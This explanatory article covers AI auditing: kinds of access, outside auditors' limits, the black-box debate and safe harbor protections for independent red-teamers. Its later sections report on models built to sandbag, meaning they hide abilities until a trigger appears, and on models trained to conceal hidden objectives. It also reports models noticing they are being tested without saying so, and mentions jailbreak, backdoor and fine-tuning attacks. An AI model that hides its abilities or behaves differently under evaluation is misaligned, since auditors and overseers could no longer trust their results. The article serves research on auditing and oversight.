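# Why AI audit researchers say black-box access is not enough

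## What an audit is, and what Raji and colleagues found outside auditors lack

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of the company that makes or uses it, against stated expectations, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own advertising. An auditor of a hiring tool may check whether the software scores women lower than equally qualified men. Audits are meant to find faults, give regulators and the public grounds for believing or doubting a company's claims, and push developers to take more care. Some are compulsory. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results.

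By convention, the type of audit depends on who carries it out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a product meets the terms of a contract, as when a city tests face recognition software it is buying for its police. A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor its contractual customer. The US Food and Drug Administration is one when it reviews a medical AI tool before sale, and so is a consultancy that an AI company hires to assess one of its products. The consultancy is less independent than the FDA, because a third-party auditor's independence depends on who selects, pays and limits it.

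An auditor's findings also depend on what the auditor is allowed to examine. A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The model combines each input with its weights in many successive steps, and the intermediate results are called activations. Gradients measure how much, and in which direction, the output would change if a weight or the input changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of new examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behavior. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished the following kinds of access.

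| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, and nothing else | An auditor submits pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the scores. |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information | An auditor reads the probabilities a model gives to possible next words and sees that a harmful answer was nearly as likely as a refusal. |
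| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | An auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model to see whether a dormant ability comes back. |
| De facto white-box | Any white-box analysis, run indirectly, without the ability to copy the weights | An auditor sends the same fine-tuning job to the company's servers and receives only the results. |
| Outside-the-box | Information about the system's making and use, such as training data, code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details | An auditor checks which groups of people hardly appear in the training data. |

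Outside-the-box access is independent of the rest. An auditor may hold a model's weights and know nothing of the data that shaped them.

### Thirteen audit schemes compared

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford examined what auditors in other industries have that outside auditors of AI lack. They observed that academics, journalists and civil society groups had uncovered some of the most striking failures of AI systems, while laws and bills at the time relied on audits that companies commission, pay for and control.

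Their method was a comparison of 13 existing audit schemes: two first-party, one second-party and ten third-party. The third-party schemes include nursing home inspections, audits of financial statements, safety tests of children's toys, organic labeling and checks on clinical trials. For each scheme they recorded five design features:

- scope, including how an audit's target comes to be selected
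- the auditor's independence
- the auditor's privileges, such as access and legal protection
- professional standards
- what happens after the audit, such as publication

In six of the ten third-party schemes, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and all six require auditors to be accredited. Two make auditors rotate between clients. Despite these differences, every scheme gives auditors some access to otherwise confidential information. Nursing home inspectors read clinical records and conduct interviews, and financial auditors visit premises and see the accounts. Outside auditors of AI often have no such access, and Raji and colleagues judged this the most significant weakness of AI auditing at the time.

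The table's comparison is a little unfair to AI companies because it sets appointed auditors beside uninvited ones. Nursing home inspectors come from state agencies with a legal mandate. A journalist investigating a nursing home has no more right to its clinical records than a journalist investigating an algorithm has to its code. The table still supports the narrower conclusion that where governments and industries have built audit schemes, they have not accepted business secrecy as a reason to keep auditors out.

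### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest single piece of evidence in the paper concerns independence and comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. There, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomized trial with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been under a duty to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. The researchers took 473 such plants and moved about half of them, at random, to a different arrangement with four parts:

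- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than proper measurement would have cost at most of them.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

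Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements at those plants found 59 percent above it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance, across all pollutants, by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance less often under the new one, so better firms signing up does not explain the change. Plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the reductions concentrated among the worst polluters.

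Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence about pay and say the government distributed the pooled money, but the researchers running the trial had raised it. The four changes were also introduced together, so nobody can tell from the trial how much of the gain was due to pay. The closest separate evidence on pay is a rise of 0.26 standard deviations in reported pollution when the accuracy bonus began, and that comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another, since a plant that can still choose its own auditor will look for a lenient one whoever pays the fee. One of the four changes, repeat readings, is itself a form of access, because a second team has to be able to get into the plant.

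Other studies that Raji and colleagues collected also suggest that the choice of auditor affects how strict an audit is. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and in an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Forcing auditors to rotate, the obvious remedy, has had mixed results because departing auditors take their knowledge of the firm with them. Independent auditors can also be inconsistent. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code, though training and peer review improved consistency in a randomized trial.

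### What the auditor gets to see

The evidence on access is thinner, and part of it concerns advance notice. In *Gaming the System*, Toffolutti, McKee and Stuckler matched patients' ratings of cleanliness at 205 English hospitals from 2011 to 2014 with the months in which inspectors came. The inspections were officially unannounced and staff got 48 hours' warning, but two hospital trusts disclosed that they had known two to five months ahead. In inspection months, 81.5 percent of patients gave the top rating, compared with 71.9 percent in other months. The rise was concentrated in hospitals that used private cleaning contractors.

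The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers compared each hospital only with itself, the difference shrank to about 2.5 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant once they excluded hospitals with few respondents. About 93 percent of the patient reports also described stays between June and August, while inspectors came mostly in the first half of the year, so there was little overlap. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would apply equally to an AI company that knows in advance which tests an auditor will run.

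Managers can also filter what auditors see, as *Monitoring the Monitors* (O'Rourke, 2000) documents. Dara O'Rourke, then at MIT, accompanied auditors from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to garment factories in Shanghai and Seoul, and checked the firm's findings on a third factory in Indonesia. The auditors had access to the factories and their records, but they asked managers to help choose which workers to interview. The managers brought those workers to the office, so they knew who was talking, for how long and about what. In China, the managers typed the figures for wages and hours into PwC's spreadsheet. The auditors missed unpaid overtime in Seoul, and in both Seoul and Indonesia they missed benzene, a carcinogen that workers were using to remove stains.

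Randy Rankin, who led PwC's factory monitoring, disputed the report in The Harvard Crimson's *Apparel Factory Report Due After Year Long* (2000), objecting that O'Rourke had extrapolated from two visits to 6,000 inspections a year. That objection is fair, since three factories cannot show how often such failures occur. But Rankin also told Greenhouse (2000), in *M.I.T. Report Says Global Accounting Firm Overlooks Factory Abuses*, that the inspectors were not trained industrial hygienists and might not have recognized the benzene. So at least one of the failures came from a lack of expertise, which no amount of access would have fixed. O'Rourke also pointed out that PwC's reports were secret and that no independent analyst had been able to evaluate its methods until then, so confidentiality had protected PwC as well as the factories from scrutiny.

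### Facebook and HireVue

Raji and colleagues' AI examples include one group of researchers whom a company tried to shut out and one auditor whom a company let in on its own terms. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) studied political advertising on Facebook without the company's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021), collected the political ads they saw and information on how those ads were targeted. Two weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook sent Edelson and McCoy a cease-and-desist letter. The Knight Institute (2021), a free-speech organization at Columbia University, reports that Facebook demanded they stop using the tool and take down their earlier results.

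Facebook disabled their accounts the following August. According to the researchers in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook shuts down NYU academics' research on ads, citing 'data scraping'* (2021), this came hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook cited its users' privacy and its obligations to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, but not trade secrets. The commission rejected Facebook's explanation in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, according to NYU's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back* (2021). Edelson and McCoy lacked even black-box access in the strict sense, because they could observe what Facebook showed people but could not choose the inputs.

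HireVue, which sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games, invited ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA is the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA read HireVue's documents, interviewed its staff and several outsiders, including advocates for minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and drew up lists of remedies with the company. ORCAA's account of the process does not mention running its own tests on HireVue's models or data. ORCAA took the company's word on whether it had carried out the remedies, and concluded that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

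The audit did prompt a useful analysis. HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for human review because they had too little content to score, and the analysis found that this rate differed by ethnicity. HireVue traced much of the gap to very short answers and changed how it handled them. An outsider with black-box access would have struggled to find the gap, because the analysis relied on the company's records of real applicants.

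In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), HireVue called the audited use "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was not necessarily representative. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that anyone who wanted to see the report, and so compare the two statements, first had to sign a legal agreement. Raji and colleagues concluded that when a company selects and pays the auditor and sets the auditor's scope and access, the audit may be functionally no different from the company auditing itself.

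### Confidentiality and mediated access

A company can object that its models are valuable secrets and that an auditor might leak them. Raji and colleagues answered that access does not have to be direct or total. Their template is the face recognition test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs companies' models through a purpose-built interface, so it can measure how often a model misidentifies people while the company's code stays confidential. Raji and colleagues called this mediated access and proposed combining it with vetting of auditors. An auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor, for example, could lose accreditation. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes the institutions Raji had in mind, including an independent board to certify auditors and oversee their work, and a national incident reporting system to help decide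 what to audit first.

They made a similar proposal for publishing audits. Auditors would register every report, and the public or vetted applicants could read a summary. This would prevent the company from editing findings before release while keeping proprietary details confidential. One precedent is the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes a summary of its evidence on a medical device after removing confidential material.

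NIST's test is a good answer to the objection for black-box access, as the table above defines it. It shows that a company can submit to outside testing of inputs and outputs without giving up its secrets. Whether auditors could work on weights and gradients just as safely is a harder question, which Casper and colleagues later addressed with the idea of de facto white-box access. Auditors also need to know what to look for. NIST had tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and began only after *Gender Shades*, an outside study, exposed such differences. In 2019, NIST reported that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

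Raji and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence is selective and incomplete because it comes from so many fields, and that it mixes audits with government inspections. They also conceded that "auditor access may only matter when auditors are also independent." Their examples cannot settle that point. PwC's auditors had access to the factories, but O'Rourke doubted their independence because their methods favored management. The NYU researchers were independent of Facebook but had almost no access. None of the industry studies varied how much an auditor could see while holding everything else fixed, so the judgment that access is the worst gap rests mainly on the AI cases.

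The analogy with the Gujarat trial is also weakest on measurement, which was the trial's greatest strength. A second reading at the same chimney could expose a false report, because the law set a limit on emissions and instruments could measure them. ORCAA observed that for fairness and bias there are "few hard and fast rules" beyond some clear legal standards, so two honest auditors with identical access to a hiring tool could still reach different verdicts.

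## Casper and colleagues' case against black-box audits

Raji and colleagues treated access as one of several weaknesses in AI auditing. Two years later, Casper and colleagues focused on access, asking what an auditor can learn at each level. Most of the 21 authors worked at universities, and three were at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Their paper is a survey and an argument. It cites more than 350 works but reports no new experiment, so its support comes from other researchers' studies, most of which were designed for other purposes.

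### What black-box tests can miss

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Guessing has proved unreliable for finding failures that only unusual inputs set off, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger). Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

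A calculation that is not in their paper shows how much an auditor can conclude from a test that finds no failures. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and an auditor tests n inputs picked at random from the kind that users send. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 0.03 percent, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

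Even this bound holds only for inputs like those tested. It does not cover users who look for weaknesses, because their inputs are not a random sample, or models that behave differently when tested.

Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. A commercial chatbot may consist of a model and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. If the chatbot declines a dangerous request, an auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters because a model that depends on a filter is unsafe when run without one.

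Results also depend on which questions the tester asks. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test in advance can correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the flaw.

Casper and colleagues' remaining objections are that black-box methods explain decisions poorly and give developers little help fixing problems. In some jurisdictions, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. Black-box methods produce explanations by changing the input and watching the output, but they often misidentify the cause. A language model's own explanations are no better, because they tend not to match how it reached the answer. To fix a problem found by black-box testing, developers mainly train the model on the examples it failed, which can leave the underlying problem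 in place.

### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues matched 15 auditing techniques with the access each one requires. The table condenses their list.

| Technique | Access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Test sets, attacks written by hand, automated attacks that use only outputs | Black-box or deeper |
| Attacks guided by the probabilities of possible next words | Grey-box or deeper |
| Attacks that use gradients or alter activations, study of internal representations, fine-tuning | De facto white-box or white-box |
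| Copying the weights | White-box only |
| Review of training data, source code and development methods, and tests designed to complement the company's own | Outside-the-box only |

Auditors estimate how badly a system can behave by using attacks, which are inputs designed to make it fail. Gradients speed up the search for attacks because they indicate which small changes to an input would push the model toward failure. The advantage is clearest for image models because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. For language models, Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. But they argue that black-box and gradient-based searches find different failures. Black-box searches often produce prompts in natural language, while gradient-based searches can find strings that look like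 nonsense and that nobody would think to try.

A black-box auditor can get some of this power indirectly. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on openly available models, then found that the same inputs worked on the closed ones. But this requires a similar open model, and it does not help with the rest of the table's third row.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the case for studying internal representations with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor might want to know whether a model answers differently when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access also makes it possible to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations which kind of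 user is present. If the probe can't tell, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics in a form it could act on, which is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of transcripts without pandering.

The example works better in principle than in practice. A capable language model will almost certainly represent a political view that the user has just stated, so the probe will usually detect it. That would not prove sycophancy, because a model can represent a fact without the fact affecting its answer. A failed probe would not be conclusive either, since a more powerful classifier might find what a simple one missed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

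Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's earlier training suppressed but did not remove. Developers train models not to explain how to commit crimes, for example, but several studies found that further training on a small number of examples made models give such harmful answers again. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore check what others could recover from it if the weights leaked or the company sold fine-tuning as a service.

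Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. An auditor who learns that a company trained its model on judgments from an unrepresentative group of people knows which biases to test for. Internal test results show what the company has already tested. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. They could do this only because the datasets were open. Documents can also show whether a company knew of a risk and what it did about it, which no test of the finished model can reveal.

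### Experiments since 2024

Researchers have since tested parts of this argument with auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams detected the model's hidden objective. The game included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often auditors would wrongly report a problem in one.

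The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, added decoys in a game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe how a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

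A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, experimented with prompts and ran probes for deception, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was a sandbagger.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the team increased its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. The team also withdrew its accusation against one harmless model. However, it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, because it had no time to retrain that model on the relevant task, and it finished with two of five verdicts right. Later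 analysis showed that training on one example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. Fine-tuning was less useful for proving that a model was sandbagging, because it sometimes improved harmless models as well.

The game supports Casper and colleagues on fine-tuning, but its rules favored white-box methods. The red team could train its models to fool black-box methods but not white-box detectors. The first phase was also not a pure black-box audit, because the blue team had results from probes, though it did not trust them enough to rely on them. The game had only one blue team and a few models, which is too little to estimate error rates. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes in its summary that the promising methods require deeper access than outside evaluators often receive.

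AuditBench, by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program, suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a bias toward Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses named the behavior.

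With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts outside the normal chat format, for instance by having the target continue raw text. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

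One of the hidden behaviors was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped find it. A black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept generating users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

This is the best evidence against reading Casper and colleagues as saying that deeper access always produces a better audit, but it has limits. The black-box gains came mainly from models trained on descriptions of their behavior, and on the hardest group of models no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent was responsible for some of the white-box failures. When a tool revealed activity related to programming contests inside a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking generic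 questions. None of the 13 sets of tools included fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks or the training data, so AuditBench leaves out the technique that worked best in the British game. Its most successful tools also need more control over the input than a public chat window offers, so an outsider would have to ask the company for that too.

White-box tools have improved since. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that trains one copy of a model to put activations into words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from those words. Agents using the method outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without seeing the model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method also revealed cases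 in which the model recognized that it was being tested but did not mention it. Because the method starts from copies of the model, an outsider cannot apply it to a closed model without the company's help.

Interpretability tools are still not reliable enough to be the only basis for an audit. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both decisions weaken one of Casper and colleagues' more ambitious hopes,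 that thoroughly understanding a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure does not exist.

Lindsey also argues that access to activations may become more important, because testers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before answering, and newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

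### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, worry instead that broad access exposes trade secrets and private data and takes time auditors do not have. They argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. They consider training data and development methods only suggestive, because the same data and methods can produce models that behave very differently. Querying the finished model gives evidence about the system people will use. It also exposes little of the company's technology, and auditors can use the same test on many systems and keep using it after a developer changes the design.

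Cen and Alur use New York City's hiring law as an example. Under the law, auditors check whether a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups at different rates. An auditor with suitable applicant data can estimate those rates from the tool's outputs, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for deeper access. They are right about this kind of question, since gradients would add little.

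Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers is over emphasis. Cen and Alur write that black-box access is not always sufficient and that it reveals nothing about developers' intentions. Citing Casper and colleagues, they add that deeper access can be more informative about repairs. The papers differ more on where to start. Cen and Alur want auditors to justify each step beyond black-box access, and they think access to the full development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues think auditors should have more access the more scrutiny a system needs, and they warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust in the system.

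Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a statistical test. If the law presumes that a system complies until an auditor proves otherwise, the company gains by revealing as little as possible. If the law presumes that the system does not comply, the company has to produce the evidence. As in the earlier calculation, ten thousand queries without a failure can overturn a presumption that a model fails more than 0.03 percent of the time, but no number of queries can establish that it never fails.

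The weakest part of Cen and Alur's case is their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. One of the sandbagging models in the British game performed well or badly depending on whether the description of its tools was indented by two spaces or four. An auditor who used the usual format would have measured real behavior and still drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model could do. Cen and Alur do list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

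### Safeguards against leaks

Casper and colleagues accept that leaks could expose a company's trade secrets and put dangerous models in the wrong hands. As a technical solution, they propose giving auditors de facto white-box access through an interface. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the finished tests to run on the real system. An auditor might still be able to reconstruct the model from some combinations of weights and activations, so they suggest letting companies object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open research problem.

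The physical option is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, also inspects nuclear facilities on site. Legal safeguards would follow those in financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to confidentiality and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk from auditors to about the level posed by a company's own employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. The comparison is reasonable, but they offer no measurements to support it, and they doubt that companies could enforce rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on staff without outside legal backing.

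These safeguards address what an auditor might take away, but leave open what an auditor may publish. The paper's other main recommendation is that auditors disclose their access and methods, since nobody can interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing how thoroughly the auditor could look. A confidentiality agreement broad enough to protect the weights could also prevent that disclosure.

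Casper and colleagues call white-box and outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", because auditors and developers can both have incentives that conflict with the public interest. In Gujarat, many pollution auditors reported false readings even though they had access to the chimneys.

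## The 2024 safe harbor proposal for independent testers

Auditors need at least black-box access, but in early 2024 researchers working without a company's invitation could not rely on having it. To use a commercial model, they had to accept terms of service that banned many of the tests they wanted to run, and the company could close their accounts or sue them if they broke those terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to close the accounts of, or sue, people who test models in good faith. Many of its 23 authors test AI models themselves, so they were partly describing their own working conditions.

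### What testers risked

An AI company's usage policy prohibits certain uses of its model, such as generating hate speech or bypassing its safety measures. A researcher testing whether the model will produce hate speech has to ask for some, which can look like abuse to the company. AI companies also have more control over researchers than social media platforms do, because most leading models require an account and a chatbot's answers, unlike public posts, are visible only to the person who asked.

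Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies, not including xAI. The table gives their main results, which describe the companies' terms in early 2024, not their current terms.

| Company | Access beyond outputs | Protection for researchers | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores for the five likeliest next words | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes |
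| Google | None | None | None found |
| Anthropic | None | Security research only, at the company's discretion | None found |
| Inflection | None | None | Yes |
| Meta | Downloadable weights | Security research only, at the company's discretion | None found |
| Midjourney | None | None | Yes |
| Cohere | None | Permission for stress tests if researchers report harmful output, but no legal promise | None found |

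"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Its authors relied on cases they knew of and withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or what led to them.

Longpre and colleagues describe a single case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. After Southen reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. In their comparison, Longpre and colleagues credit Midjourney with an appeals process,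 but they say Southen had no opportunity to appeal.

Midjourney also changed its terms, and the authors believe it did so to deter copyright research. In the clause they quote, though, Midjourney threatens only users who "knowingly infringe someone else's intellectual property" and cost the company money. A researcher who generated a near copy of a movie frame to show that it was possible could not be sure whether the clause applied.

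The rest of the evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to go first, some studied text because images were more provocative, and some showed their results only to close contacts. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its researcher access program.

Longpre and colleagues warn that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who decided against safety research, including those who feared being sued. It may therefore undercount the people the terms deterred. It may also overstate the problem, since researchers with a grievance had more reason to talk about it. Longpre and colleagues also report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Much of the research they knew of used OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. Researchers could download the Llama models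 and test them without an account that Meta could close.

### The legal safe harbor

Under the proposal, companies would make two commitments. One, the legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, in particular under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD.

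The company would treat good-faith testing as authorized under the first law and bring no claim under the second. It would also waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

Most of the proposal's examples of legal danger come from computer security. Its example from AI is The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI claimed that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case. The case shows that an AI company was willing to describe unwelcome testing as hacking. But the newspaper was already OpenAI's opponent in court, so the example is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic.

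Several companies already had safe harbors for security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered giving up this power the most important condition for companies to meet in a legal safe harbor. A company has an interest in finding bad faith when the results embarrass it, and a researcher cannot plan a study around a promise that the company can withdraw after seeing them. Under the proposal, a researcher would have to be able to justify the work in court.

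In return, researchers would test only the systems a company's policy covers and avoid harming users. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would break the law. The delay would give the company time to fix a flaw without letting it block findings it dislikes.

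The safe harbor would not protect researchers from prosecution, because companies cannot waive criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose. The proposal called for governments to issue guidance, as the US Department of Justice did in 2022 when it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

### The technical safe harbor

A company that has promised not to sue researchers can still close their accounts. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would also promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts for good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways for a company to distinguish researchers from abusers.

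One option in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" is for universities, nonprofits or public bodies to approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organization's own keys to the model. The AI company could trace any misuse to the organization, which would be responsible for it. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The paper acknowledges that a company could defeat the purpose by choosing only a few partners or leaving out its critics.

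The alternative is a fair appeal after a suspension. Researchers would register their plans beforehand, and the company would check any account it flagged against the register. A registered researcher who was suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a deadline of, say, 30 days.

Registration could exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to protect. One test the paper suggests is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognized research institution. The paper lists an institution for each of its 23 authors except Southen.

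Longpre and colleagues argue that people who misused a model could not get protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what they did, which others would judge afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. This argument comes from an earlier Knight Institute proposal for research on social media.

The reply works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the record and a malicious user remains as liable as before. It is less convincing for suspensions, which are meant to stop harm in progress. If a user is extracting instructions for a weapon, a finding of bad faith a month later is too late. To deal with this, Longpre and colleagues sketch a system in which the company could suspend any unregistered account at once. It could even suspend a registered one if it still had concerns, as long as it gave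 its reasons to the researcher's organization. This makes the technical safe harbor closer to a right to a fair hearing than to protection from suspension. Longpre and colleagues accept that the risks of misuse need more empirical study.

With both commitments in place, researchers would still have only black-box access, with all the limits that Casper and colleagues described. Longpre and colleagues cite the Casper paper and agree that rigorous research needs deeper access, but they regard protection from retaliation as the minimum.

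### The open letter and the companies' answers

On March 5, 2024, Longpre and colleagues released an open letter asking companies for both commitments. More than 300 people signed it within weeks, including academics, artists, journalists and lawyers, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. The total later passed 350.

OpenAI responded to a draft of the paper in late January, before the letter came out, by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper called this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but said it was unclear exactly which activities the extension covered.

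By the campaigners' own account, the wider response was weak. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Three of the paper's authors wrote in a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists that few of the companies had kept the promise. In a February 2025 policy brief for Stanford HAI, the letter's organizers found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

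### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also tried to get legal protection without the companies' consent. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions to section 1201 every three years, and in the 2024 round it considered one for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption (Federal Register, 2024). The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed.

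The office did not object to the research. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), it concluded that section 1201 probably did not prohibit what the researchers described, for reasons that differed by technique:

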